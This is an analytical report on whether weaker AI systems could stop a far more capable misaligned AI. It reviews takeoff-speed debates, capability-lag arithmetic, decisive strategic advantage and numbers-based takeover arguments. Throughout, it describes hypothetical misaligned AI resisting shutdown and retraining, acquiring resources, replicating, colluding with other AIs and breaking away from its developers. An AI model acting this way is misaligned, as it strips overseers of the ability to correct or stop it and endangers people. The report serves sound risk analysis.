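# Could other AI systems stop a misaligned AI that is far more capable than they are?

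## The question and the argument behind it

Companies now build AI systems that plan and act with little supervision, and some researchers fear that one of these systems will be misaligned, meaning that it will pursue goals that its developers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. Most writing on the danger is about whether people could control such a system. But rival companies, governments and armies would also be running many other AI systems, and it is natural to hope that these would restrain the misaligned one, much as states have sometimes allied against a state that grew too strong. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, expects good AI to beat bad AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, expects AI systems to coordinate with one another and exclude people.

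### Why a misaligned AI might seek power

Developers train a modern AI system, a large neural network, by rewarding outputs they like rather than by programming its goals directly, and the system ends up with whatever tendencies earned the reward. Sometimes the reward is a poor measure of what the developers want. Researchers once rewarded a system for the height of a red Lego brick, hoping that it would stack the brick on a blue one, and it learned to tip the brick up instead. Sometimes the system learns a goal that fits its training and little else. An agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake, and it ignored the chests where keys were plentiful. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) describes both cases in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* but doubts that they show much. MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* makes the general claim that he resists,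 which is that training shapes behaviour but developers have no method for verifying the goal behind it, so the system will probably learn a proxy that diverges from the intended goal as the system grows more capable. The essay compares this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and gave them a taste for sugar and fat that served them well until people invented junk food.

A misaligned system need not be dangerous. Thorstad gives the example of one that values green tea slightly too highly, which would worry nobody. The argument for danger is about the means a system would use to reach its goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) begins with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A very capable system might therefore care about nothing except the decimals of pi. His second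 thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate goals help with nearly every final goal. An agent with plans for the future is more likely to achieve them if it still exists, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it has nothing like a fear of death. It is also more likely to achieve them if it keeps the same goal, so it has a reason to resist retraining. Better reasoning, better technology and more resources help too. Even a modest goal does not obviously limit how much of these an agent would seek. An agent that aims to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck the count, as long as doing so didn't interfere with anything else it cared about.

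In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses a formal model to test how generally this holds. He assumes we know nothing about an agent's final goals, so its utility function is drawn at random over a finite set of outcomes, with no outcome favoured in advance. The agent then chooses between branches of a decision tree. Roughly, a branch confers more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney defines "wider" in four ways, and for three of them he shows that the agent is more likely to take the more powerful branch.

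He also proves a limit, which is that we can't always say which branch offers an agent more power, in a sense that predicts behaviour, without knowing something about its goal. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. A "veto" branch lets the agent rule out any one outcome, then picks from the other nine with equal probability. A "boost" branch lets it raise any one outcome's chance to 3 in 12, leaving each of the others at 1 in 12. An agent that is content with nine of the outcomes and wants to avoid the tenth chooses the veto. An agent that cares about only one outcome chooses the boost, because that gives it a 1 in 4 chance of getting that outcome instead of 1 in 9.

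This problem doesn't arise with absolute power, because no agent in the model could do better than a position from which it can bring about any outcome for certain. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the prediction of power-seeking is most useful for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may be of little use for agents in a crowded world, where grabbing for power is risky and rules out other good things. Bostrom similarly cautions that rivals of similar power complicate the reasons he lists, in ways that he thought nobody yet fully understood. A capability lead is how much better one system is than the next best at the tasks that matter for gaining or resisting power. Such a lead would make a system harder to stop, and on this argument it is also a good part of the reason to expect the system to seek power at all.

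Thorstad's own, deeper objection is that even if power would help an agent reach its goals, it does not follow that the agent will pursue power, let alone pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. The argument for catastrophe therefore requires extreme misalignment, and the usual examples of that come from very simple systems. By contrast, when he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research.

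That is a weak test, because a chat with a philosopher is far from a real opportunity and, as MIRI argues, a system can give the answers its developers want on an ethics exam without having the values. Still, the logical gap Thorstad identifies is real, and experiments have not closed it. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They asked whether each study measures what it claims to measure, covers the whole property, and would carry over to real use. No study scored high on carrying over to real use. They called loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the grades are a poor guide to the models of late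 2026.

For most of this report, we can assume that a misaligned AI does seek power, because Thorstad's doubts are much more about how often a contest between it and other AI systems would arise than about who would win.

### Losing control, and to whom

A misaligned AI system might still be under control if the safety measures around it are good enough, as Uuk and colleagues note. Loss of control begins when people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their interests. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a definition in which regaining control must be either extremely costly or impossible, and builds its framework on the difference between those two cases. Other AI systems might matter a great deal because they could keep a loss of control recoverable.

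*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a broad definition of loss of control. It can involve one AI system or many, and people may either have control taken from them or give it away by handing over decisions until nobody can follow them. A takeover is the narrower case in which one or more AI systems seize lasting control over the world's decisions.

If a single AI system took control of the world, the result would be a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. The term is neutral, since a singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship.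 Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form some kind of singleton. Writers on AI call an outcome unipolar if one AI system holds the power that shapes the future, and multipolar if several do. Before a unipolar outcome, one system would gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a position strong enough to dominate the world against all opposition.

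Bostrom also explains why a world divided into many states is comforting. If one state ruins itself, others overtake it or intervene, and some of its people leave. Technology and ideas come in from elsewhere, and more flourishing societies give reformers a model. None of these checks exist under a bad singleton. The hope that other AI systems will restrain a misaligned one depends on something like these checks surviving.

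### What "stopping" could mean

People who disagree about whether weaker systems could stop a stronger one often have different jobs in mind. One person might mean detecting that a system is misaligned, or what it is trying to do, in time to act. Another might mean denying it resources such as computing power, money, network access and the chance to run more copies of itself. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to prepare to deny resources across the whole industry through what they call an Off Switch, the technical and legal means to monitor and restrict frontier AI work, partly through controls on specialised chips.

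Defence means making a hostile system's attacks fail while it is still at large, for example by repairing the software it would break into or stockpiling vaccines. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defence because some technologies, especially biological weapons, look much easier to attack with than to defend against.

Deterrence means threatening a loss great enough that the system never attacks. Barnett and Scher discuss a version between states, in which each holds back its AI projects for fear that rivals will sabotage them. They think this is stable only while rivals can observe and reach one another's projects. With a software agent, it is also harder to know what to threaten. Bostrom observes in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent that can copy itself need not care much about any particular copy. Destroying a data centre may therefore matter little to it, and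 a deterrent would have to put its goal at risk, because that is what it would protect.

Disabling the system once it has begun to act means reaching every copy. It is unclear whether current systems could spread copies of themselves unaided. Uuk and colleagues found two studies of autonomous replication, with conflicting results, and rated the evidence "speculative".

Of these jobs, disabling an active system is the closest to a direct contest of capability. Detection and denial can happen early, perhaps before the misaligned system is far ahead of anyone, and they may not require equal capability.

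### Which other AI systems?

The phrase "other AI systems" covers allies, rivals and duplicates. Some would be defensive AI, meaning systems that follow their operators' intentions and help them detect or resist a hostile AI. LeCun's optimism depends on these defensive systems.

Some of the other AI systems would also be misaligned, but with different goals. A system whose goal is to calculate pi would have a reason to stop one that makes paperclips from taking the world's computers, since it could use them itself. But that goal wouldn't lead it to care what happens to people, and it might have reason to consider cooperating if the paperclip maker offered it a share of the computers.

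A company may run many thousands of copies of one model, but they should not count as thousands of independent checks. If the original is misaligned, a copy set to watch it is misaligned in the same way. Bostrom suggests in *The Superintelligent Will* that we might do better to tell software agents apart by their final values than by their bodies or memories. In *What is a Singleton?* he allows that any number of individuals who share the same values can together make up one "agency". Copies whose goals refer to themselves ("maximise *my* reward") are an exception in principle, because they would want different things, but a defence should not depend on a misaligned model having goals of this kind.

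### The argument in five premises

The case for doubting that other AI systems would save us comes to five claims.

1. One system becomes far more capable than every other.
2. Such a lead would defeat the rest even if they combined.
3. The rest could not notice and prepare a defence in time.
4. The rest would not all resist.
5. Even if AI systems do check one another, people are not thereby protected.

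The argument for the case in which one system is far ahead depends on premises 1 to 3 all being true. Premise 2 compares the two sides once the lead exists, while premise 3 is about the time before an attack, when the gap may be smaller and the others could still raise an alarm, cut off computing power or build up defences. Someone can therefore accept that a finished superintelligence would defeat all opponents and still deny that any system would get the chance to become one. Requiring all three premises also makes the argument weaker than any single premise. A reader who gives each premise a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all three together only about 34 percent.

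Many people also reject premise 1. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts published expert views by what they predict. Those who expect the first builder of superintelligence to dominate everyone else base this on AI systems carrying out AI research themselves, which would compound a small early lead. A large and varied group rejects the premise because they expect AI to take over much human work without letting any one actor prevail over all others. Those who expect human extinction or permanent disempowerment do not all rely on the premise. In some of their scenarios one system suddenly turns on people, while in others people gradually cede control to many systems.

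This is why premises 4 and 5 are separate from the chain. They would be reasons for doubt even if no system ever took the lead. Premise 4 covers AI systems that stand aside, or that make a deal with the misaligned one at people's expense. As worded, it is a weak claim, because a coalition can lose a few members and still win. It becomes a serious reason for doubt if the defence needed the systems that defected. Premise 5 is that people may not benefit even if the AI systems do restrain one another. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control through AI disruption alone, without any AI gaining control. Two evenly matched systems could fight to a standstill and destroy much of what people depend on.

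To be confident that other AI systems would protect people, an optimist has to refute at least one of premises 1, 2 and 3, and also answer premises 4 and 5. The sceptic has a difficulty too if Tarsney is right, because the general reasons for expecting an AI to seek power are weakest when rivals are evenly matched, and that is when the sceptic's case depends on premises 4 and 5 alone. A sceptic who gives up premise 1 needs another reason to think that evenly matched systems would collude or fight, or else has to argue that people would hand over control without any AI having to seize it.

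## Will one AI system pull far ahead of the rest?

The leading AI companies are currently close together, so for premise 1 to be true, a small lead must grow into a very large one. The cause usually proposed is an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing growth in capability once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. How fast capability would grow is a separate question from how many projects would share in the growth. Even a very fast explosion would not make premise 1 true if every project advanced together, but a slower one might if it were confined to a single project.

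### One project or the whole economy

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether one AI system would pull far ahead of the rest in a long series of blog posts, including Hanson's *Test Near, Apply Far* (2008), and they held a live debate in 2011. Both expected machine intelligence to speed up growth enormously. Yudkowsky thought the growth would probably happen in one place. He imagined a small team with "a brain in a box in a basement" finding a few deep insights and building an AI good enough to reprogram itself, which would then improve until it was far ahead of everything else. He called this "FOOM". He usually spoke of it taking hours or weeks, but said during the debate that his argument would still hold if it took two years. Hanson expected many AI systems to improve together, trading with and copying from one another, so that no project could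 do without the rest.

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) gives most of his reasons for expecting a sudden jump in AI capability. The main one is recursion, meaning that an AI that improves its own design also gets better at designing, whereas people have improved technology for centuries with brains that stayed much the same. He compares this to reinvesting the returns on a bond, which turns steady growth, y = mt, into compound growth, dy/dt = my. When a whole chain of processes feeds back into itself like this, he expected progress either to fade or to become too fast for people to follow, because only a very particular rate of diminishing returns would keep it between the two. A commenter on the post pointed out that m can take any value, so the equation alone doesn't show whether growth would be slow or fast.

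Yudkowsky also thought that an AI's self-improvement might speed up because it gains resources from outside. Suppose an AI runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that its planned changes will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly secured computers on the internet, or legally rents a great many, and has 10,000 times the computing power. Even if that makes it only ten times faster at improving itself, every later improvement also runs on all the new machines. He compared this to a pile of uranium, where adding more of the same metal can start a chain reaction. He saw a further hint in evolution, because human and chimpanzee brains are anatomically similar but only humans produced a civilisation. He called this a light hint because the two lineages have had a long time to diverge.

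None of this favours a single project if the others can copy each improvement. Yudkowsky argued in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* that they mostly couldn't. The AI projects of 2008 had incompatible designs and took little from one another. He wrote that even two AIs running the same code would each form their own concepts when they first saw an apple, so their thoughts about it would in effect be in different languages. An AI could change its own code far more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with a different design. AIs that understood one another's algorithms well enough to translate between them would be able to do AI theory, and he expected the intelligence explosion to have started by then.

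Hanson compared AI with three earlier jumps in growth, which came with the arrival of humans, then farming, then industry, and asked how much the pioneers gained each time. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely, because the two had little way to share technology. Farming spread roughly half through farmers expanding and half through locals copying them. Edinburgh gained some advantage from industrializing early, but it didn't take over the world. Northern Europe came closer, although its regions needed one another. On this reading, a pioneer's lead depends mostly on how easily others can copy and trade, and Hanson expected AI to resemble industry. New technologies usually start in many forms and settle on a standard, and groups that share a standard usually beat those who start from scratch alone.

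Hanson also doubted that an AI could grow so fast. He estimated that an unimportant AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or some sixty doublings, to take over the world in a week. Yudkowsky replied that this wasn't his claim. He expected some years of ordinary work to bring an AI to a critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude before it could build molecular machinery, and more after that. He thought the visible flaws in human thinking showed there was plenty of room for such gains. Hanson answered that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. His objection seems hard to dismiss, because room for improvement is not evidence that improvements are easy to find. Hanson still gave Yudkowsky's scenario a small chance of being true and was glad that somebody was working on it.

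### How the debate has aged

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written about fifteen years after the debate began, gives Hanson a slight edge on the predictions that events have since tested. Yudkowsky was right, though, that little would come of Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts that Hanson thought promising. He was also right to expect AI before computer emulations of human brains.

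Hanson did better on the points that bear on premise 1. AI projects converged on neural networks, and largely on one design, the transformer, so an improvement to it helps with speech, images and text. Engineers routinely adapt a network trained for one job to another, and they can sometimes merge two related networks by averaging their internal numbers, which would hardly work if each network encoded what it had learned in its own way. Computing power also turned out to matter much more than Yudkowsky expected. He had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. A project that needs a data centre can't be run in a basement, so its rivals have some chance of noticing it in advance.

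The review is slightly too favorable to Hanson. In 2008 he dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture, and developers have since made a lot of progress by doing something quite similar. But he also said that an AI would have to inherit large chunks of what people already know, and training on human writing is one way to do this.

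A bigger limit of this record is that it covers a period when people did the research and often published it, while Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens once AI systems do the research. A company that stopped publishing and left the work to its own models could keep its improvements secret, even though any rival could use them if it had them. So events have undermined his technical reason for expecting one project to pull away, but commercial secrecy could still allow it.

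### Gradual can still be fast

In *Takeoff speeds*, the alignment researcher Christiano (2018) gives a different argument against a sudden leap. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. An incredibly capable AI should therefore be preceded by one that is nearly as capable, which would already bring nearly as much growth and military power. A superintelligence would then arrive in a world that earlier AI had already transformed, with many strong systems in it. As for the chimpanzees, evolution was not selecting them for the ability to build technology. Developers do try to make each model as useful as they can, so they are less likely to miss an easy and enormous improvement.

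*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 percent growth a year, a doubling takes about 23 years, so even his slow takeoff would be far faster than any global growth people have lived through. He gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

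Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions come first but doubts that they are nearly as good in the ways that matter. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, it was almost critical but produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers' prototypes were not just slightly slower aeroplanes. His disagreement with Christiano depends heavily on whether AI has a similar threshold. Steady progress so far is only weak evidence for Christiano's view, since a pile also looks unremarkable until it goes critical.

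Christiano's argument is about the best AI in the world at each moment, and it leaves open how far behind the second best will be. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares gradual progress to the side of Mount Everest, which rises without sudden jumps but is still steep. In the researcher Tom Davidson's model, AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. If the first stage went at an even rate, a rival eight weeks behind would be able to do about 96 percent of jobs when the leader could do them all. That gap is small, but it could become large over the following year.

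### How a fixed lag becomes a growing gap

A system's lag is how much later it reaches a given capability than the leader does. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every D weeks and its rival's lag is always L weeks. The leader's capability doubles L/D times in L weeks, so at any moment the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable as its rival.

| Doubling time | Lag of 2 weeks | Lag of 8 weeks | Lag of 26 weeks |
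|---|---|---|---|
| 16 weeks | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 4 weeks | 1.4 | 4 | 91 |
| 1 week | 4 | 256 | 67 million |

Ordinary compound growth does not widen the ratio between the leader's capability and its rival's. If both projects double in capability every 16 weeks, a leader that starts 1.4 times ahead stays 1.4 times ahead. The ratio widens only if the doubling time shortens as capability rises. In Yudkowsky's equation, dy/dt = my^p, where y is capability, the ratio stays constant if p is 1 and grows if p is above 1. If p is below 1, the ratio shrinks towards 1, because the leader runs into diminishing returns while the rival is still catching up. The dispute about diminishing returns is therefore also a dispute about premise 1.

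If two projects follow the same law of growth and take nothing from each other, the lag between them stays fixed even as everything else accelerates. The rival reaches each stage L weeks after the leader, however fast progress becomes, because its own research speeds up in the same way L weeks later.

The top of Yudkowsky's range, six orders of magnitude, is about 20 doublings. Spread evenly over his two-year version, that is one doubling about every five weeks, so a rival eight weeks behind would have about a third of the leader's capability. The doublings would probably come faster towards the end, which would widen the gap. Even so, a two-year explosion would put the leader far ahead only if the lag were long or the pace very uneven. With Hanson's sixty doublings in a week, a rival one day behind would trail by a factor of nearly 400.

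The formula is a poor forecast in several ways, most obviously because rivals take things from each other. Published methods shorten the lag, as do staff who change employers and developers who train their model on the outputs of a better one. Theft can remove the lag overnight. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that some analysts expect espionage to make any national lead short-lived. But a thief gets only the version of the model that was stolen, and needs enough computing power to run it and keep improving it. A stolen copy of a misaligned model also wouldn't be an independent check on the original.

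Computing power also limits how short D can get. An AI may think of a better training method in an afternoon, but testing it may take thousands of chips for weeks. If each round of improvement takes a three-month training run, an eight-week lead is less than one round. Better chips take longer still, because factories have to make them. An AI could escape part of this limit if it could improve itself without retraining or use its existing chips much more efficiently.

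Finally, the ratio compares the length of the tasks that systems can handle, so a ratio of four doesn't mean the leader has four times its rival's money, chips or weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even the most brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production before they change anything. The question of what a given lead would let its holder do to the others falls under premise 2.

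### Who leads now, and by how much

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one Capabilities Index. It counted 17 changes at the top of the index between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay there of about seven weeks. This turnover makes it unlikely that any system has already started to pull away. But the length of a stay doesn't measure how far behind the rivals were, because a rival that overtakes after seven weeks may have been almost ready when the leader came out, or may have jumped well past it.

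The nearest thing to a measurement of D comes from the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, judged by how long those tasks take a skilled person. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months. A leader eight weeks ahead would then be about 1.4 times as capable on this measure, as shown in the top row of the table.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. On the Intelligence Index published by the firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in September 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53. Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro and claimed the lead among open models. The difference in points doesn't translate directly into months, but defenders who have only open models would start from a larger gap than the one between the leading companies.

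All of these figures describe models that outsiders can test, but a company may use a stronger one internally for months. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not released (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Outsiders can't tell how far ahead that model is of its rivals' unreleased ones. If an explosion begins, it will probably begin inside a company, with a model that is on no public index. A close race on the public indexes is therefore weaker evidence against premise 1 than it looks. Rendall and colleagues argue that states face a related problem, because nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, and existing assessments of it are imprecise and often wrong.

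### AI systems doing AI research

Whether D will shrink depends mostly on how much of the research AI systems can take over. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September 2026 it added a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August.

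These are large changes, but the company rated itself, partly using its own models. The share of work done by AI also doesn't directly show how much faster the work gets done. If AI systems did 80 percent of a job instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the job would go at most five times as fast, and writing code is only part of AI research.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. A person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI's target for a full automated researcher is March 2028.

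However, Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) find that the feedback loops in AI research are not yet self-sustaining. Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile helps show why this matters. Let k be the number of further improvements, of equal size, that each improvement leads to without extra human effort. If k is below 1, each improvement that people make eventually produces a total of 1 + k + k² + …, or 1/(1 − k), improvements, including the original. A k of 0.5 doubles the progress that comes from human research and a k of 0.9 multiplies it by ten, but in both cases progress stops when people stop doing research. If k is above 1, progress can continue without them.

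So AI could speed up research a great deal, and D could fall a long way, before the speedup became self-sustaining. The finding rules out a runaway explosion now, but not the smaller acceleration that would begin to lengthen the present lags. Even if k passed 1, AI progress would not leap ahead instantly, because a new AI model takes months to produce. In plutonium, neutrons produce more neutrons almost immediately, and Yudkowsky notes that output can double in a tenth of a second with k at only 1.0006.

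Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". If he is right, no one company has the acceleration to itself, and a lone project in a basement is less likely to pull far ahead. By the formula, though, the gap between two companies still grows if they accelerate equally but stay eight weeks apart. To keep the gap from growing, the lag would have to shrink as fast as the doubling time, which requires ideas or models to leak more quickly as research speeds up. That could happen, since rivals would have better AI to help them work out what the leader had done, but it might not if the leader's best ideas never left its own servers.

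### Trying to keep the gap from opening

Amodei made that remark in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), where he proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Such proposals bear directly on premise 1. If every leading project holds its growth to an agreed rate, D stays long, and a lag of weeks remains a modest difference in capability. The slower pace would also give followers time to catch up.

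That last effect is the main political objection to them. Donald Trump wants the United States to keep its lead over China and has vowed never to stifle AI. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has suggested that an industry-wide slowdown isn't necessary, and he favours policies that speed up American innovation and slow down geopolitical rivals. On this view, a large gap is desirable as long as the United States is ahead.

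Rendall and colleagues reply that at most one side can win such a race and it may not be the United States, that the race itself could provoke a war, and that people might lose control of the winning system. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The third danger matters most here, because a national lead helps the nation only if the leading system does what its developers intend. If that system is misaligned, no other system can match it for as long as the lead lasts.

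In practice, an agreement binds only those who join it. If the careful companies slow down and a careless one does not, the project most likely to build a misaligned system could take the lead. The signatories would also have to trust what the others say about their unreleased models. Of Amodei's three steps, embedded evaluators are best suited to that problem. This is also the step that Anthropic has committed to unilaterally and that Altman has pledged to match.

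## Could the leading system defeat all the others together?

Premise 2 is that one misaligned system far ahead of the others would defeat them all, even if they combined against it. Nobody has observed such a contest, so the arguments on both sides rely on military history and simple arithmetic.

### What would count as a decisive advantage

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as enough technology and other assets to dominate the world completely. He distinguishes having this advantage from choosing to use it.

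How powerful a system must be to defeat all the others together depends on how capable and well prepared they are. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Similarly, an AI system that could overpower the world as it is now might fail in a world where many other AI systems had spent a year repairing software and watching for attacks. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that if the United States reached superintelligence a week before China, and Chinese AI stayed nearly as good, American supremacy would not automatically follow.

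Dominating the world is also harder than wrecking it. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala (2019) argues that focusing only on domination may be unwise, because an AI could cause a catastrophe with what he calls a major strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to put human society at catastrophic risk. His example, in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), is an AI that acts too early and kills "merely" hundreds of millions of people. So even if premise 2 is false and the other systems would eventually win, the contest could still be one of the worst events in history.

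Sotala adds that an AI with no aim to rule might still turn on its developers to gain more freedom to act and a position from which it could defeat takeover attempts by more powerful AIs. A strong rival could therefore give a weaker misaligned system a reason to break away early.

He also doesn't think a decisive advantage has to come from a sudden leap. In one of the four routes in his *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), AI systems gradually make up more of the economy, which strengthens the incentive to give them more control. An AI that had gained a lot of power this way might later find a means of becoming far more powerful.

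### The American nuclear monopoly

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Bostrom thinks that it may have had a decisive military advantage, or at least the means to get one by building up its arsenal and then threatening to destroy the industry behind any rival nuclear programme. Some prominent intellectuals, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, wanted it to threaten or launch a first strike. In 1946 the American government instead proposed the Baruch plan, under which it would have given up its monopoly to an international agency and the permanent members of the UN Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin saw that the other members could easily outvote him, and refused.

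Bostrom lists several reasons why people might not use such an advantage, and he doubts that the same reasons would restrain an AI. States, for example, care more about keeping what they have than about gaining more, and few would risk all their territory for a 10 percent chance of ten times as much. An agent that valued territory in proportion to its size would be indifferent to that bet, and would take it if the chance were any higher. People also follow moral rules, settle for outcomes that are good enough, and worry that a drastic plan will go wrong. An AI might have no such rules, and a superintelligent one might have less reason to be unsure about the result.

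Conspirators also have to fear one another. If 60 people out of 100 seize power and shut out the other 40, then 35 of those 60 can shut out the remaining 25. Bostrom points out that a single unified agent doesn't have this problem. Many copies of one model that share a goal should mostly avoid it too. It is much less clear that a group of different AI systems would, since each would have to worry about whether the others would shut it out next.

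The last reason is the harm an attack would cause. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale quotes Dwight Eisenhower's objection to a preventive nuclear war: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." Bostrom replies that greater superiority would reduce the harm. He imagines a country so far ahead that it could disarm all the others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone.

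The United States may not have been able to dominate the world while it alone had nuclear weapons. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), a post for an online reading group on *Superintelligence*, one commenter argued that it could have done so by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly making more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army and most of its factories to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it and might have led it to overrun the rest of Europe. If the second commenter is right, the episode is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, and it shows that even sole possession of an extraordinary weapon doesn't easily lead to control of the world.

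### How long a lead would be long enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claims in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo tried to work out how large the lead would have to be in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He accepted for the sake of argument that there would be no sudden leap, and assumed, following a remark by Christiano, that the arrival of advanced AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

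He then compared countries across time using Elo ratings, which rank chess players and in which a 400-point lead means winning about 90 percent of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a modern fighter plane could shoot down planes thirty years older until it ran out of ammunition. He concluded that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of thirty years earlier. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years should be enough. He gave at least a 30 percent chance that some AI project could gain a decisive advantage in such a future.

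In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo withdrew an important part of the argument. He had assumed that a project could maintain a lead of this length by keeping its ideas secret. But if everyone innovates ten times faster, it takes ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead. When most of a project's progress comes from public discoveries, its lead in time shrinks as the whole field speeds up. He still held that a lead of this length would be enough if a project somehow had one.

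That remaining claim depends on how quickly the leading AI's designs can be built, which the comparison with Germany leaves out. An army sent back from 1939 to 1910 would arrive with its tanks and aircraft already built, but an AI that is ahead in research still needs somebody to build its better designs. If AI made research 100 times faster but construction only three times faster, a four-month lead would be worth about 33 years of research and one year of construction. Kokotajlo's estimate is reasonable if research and construction speed up together, as his assumption implies, but much too short if construction lags far behind.

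He also considered whether the others could form a coalition and deny the leader their technology. He thought this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI research depends more on a few talented people talking to one another than on the whole economy. He added that a successful coalition would be another project, so one project could still gain a decisive advantage. This second reply answers the objection to his thesis but doesn't support premise 2, because if the winning project is a coalition of everyone else, the misaligned system has lost.

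### The argument from numbers

An AI might not have to be more intelligent than people to overpower them. In his Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky assumes a system that can do only what a person could do working remotely from a computer. He argues that training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains one can immediately run a huge number of copies.

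His figures, adapted from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, are for human-level AI arriving around 2036. Training takes 10^30 operations, and a running copy uses 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year. That many copies would be equal to about 6 percent of the world's five billion or so people of working age. If every copy worked 168 hours a week instead of 40, they would do the work of about 1.3 billion people. They could also earn money to rent more chips, and look for ways to run more copies on each chip.

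These numbers are uncertain. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, for example, there would be only 30 million. But that would still be a very large workforce with one employer, and it could grow quickly. Karnofsky compares it to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet.

He considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, so no single one could bring down civilisation. He calls this a reasonable reply to many horror stories about new military technology. But if AI systems collectively have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate, he thinks the balance among their owners doesn't help and the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans matter instead.

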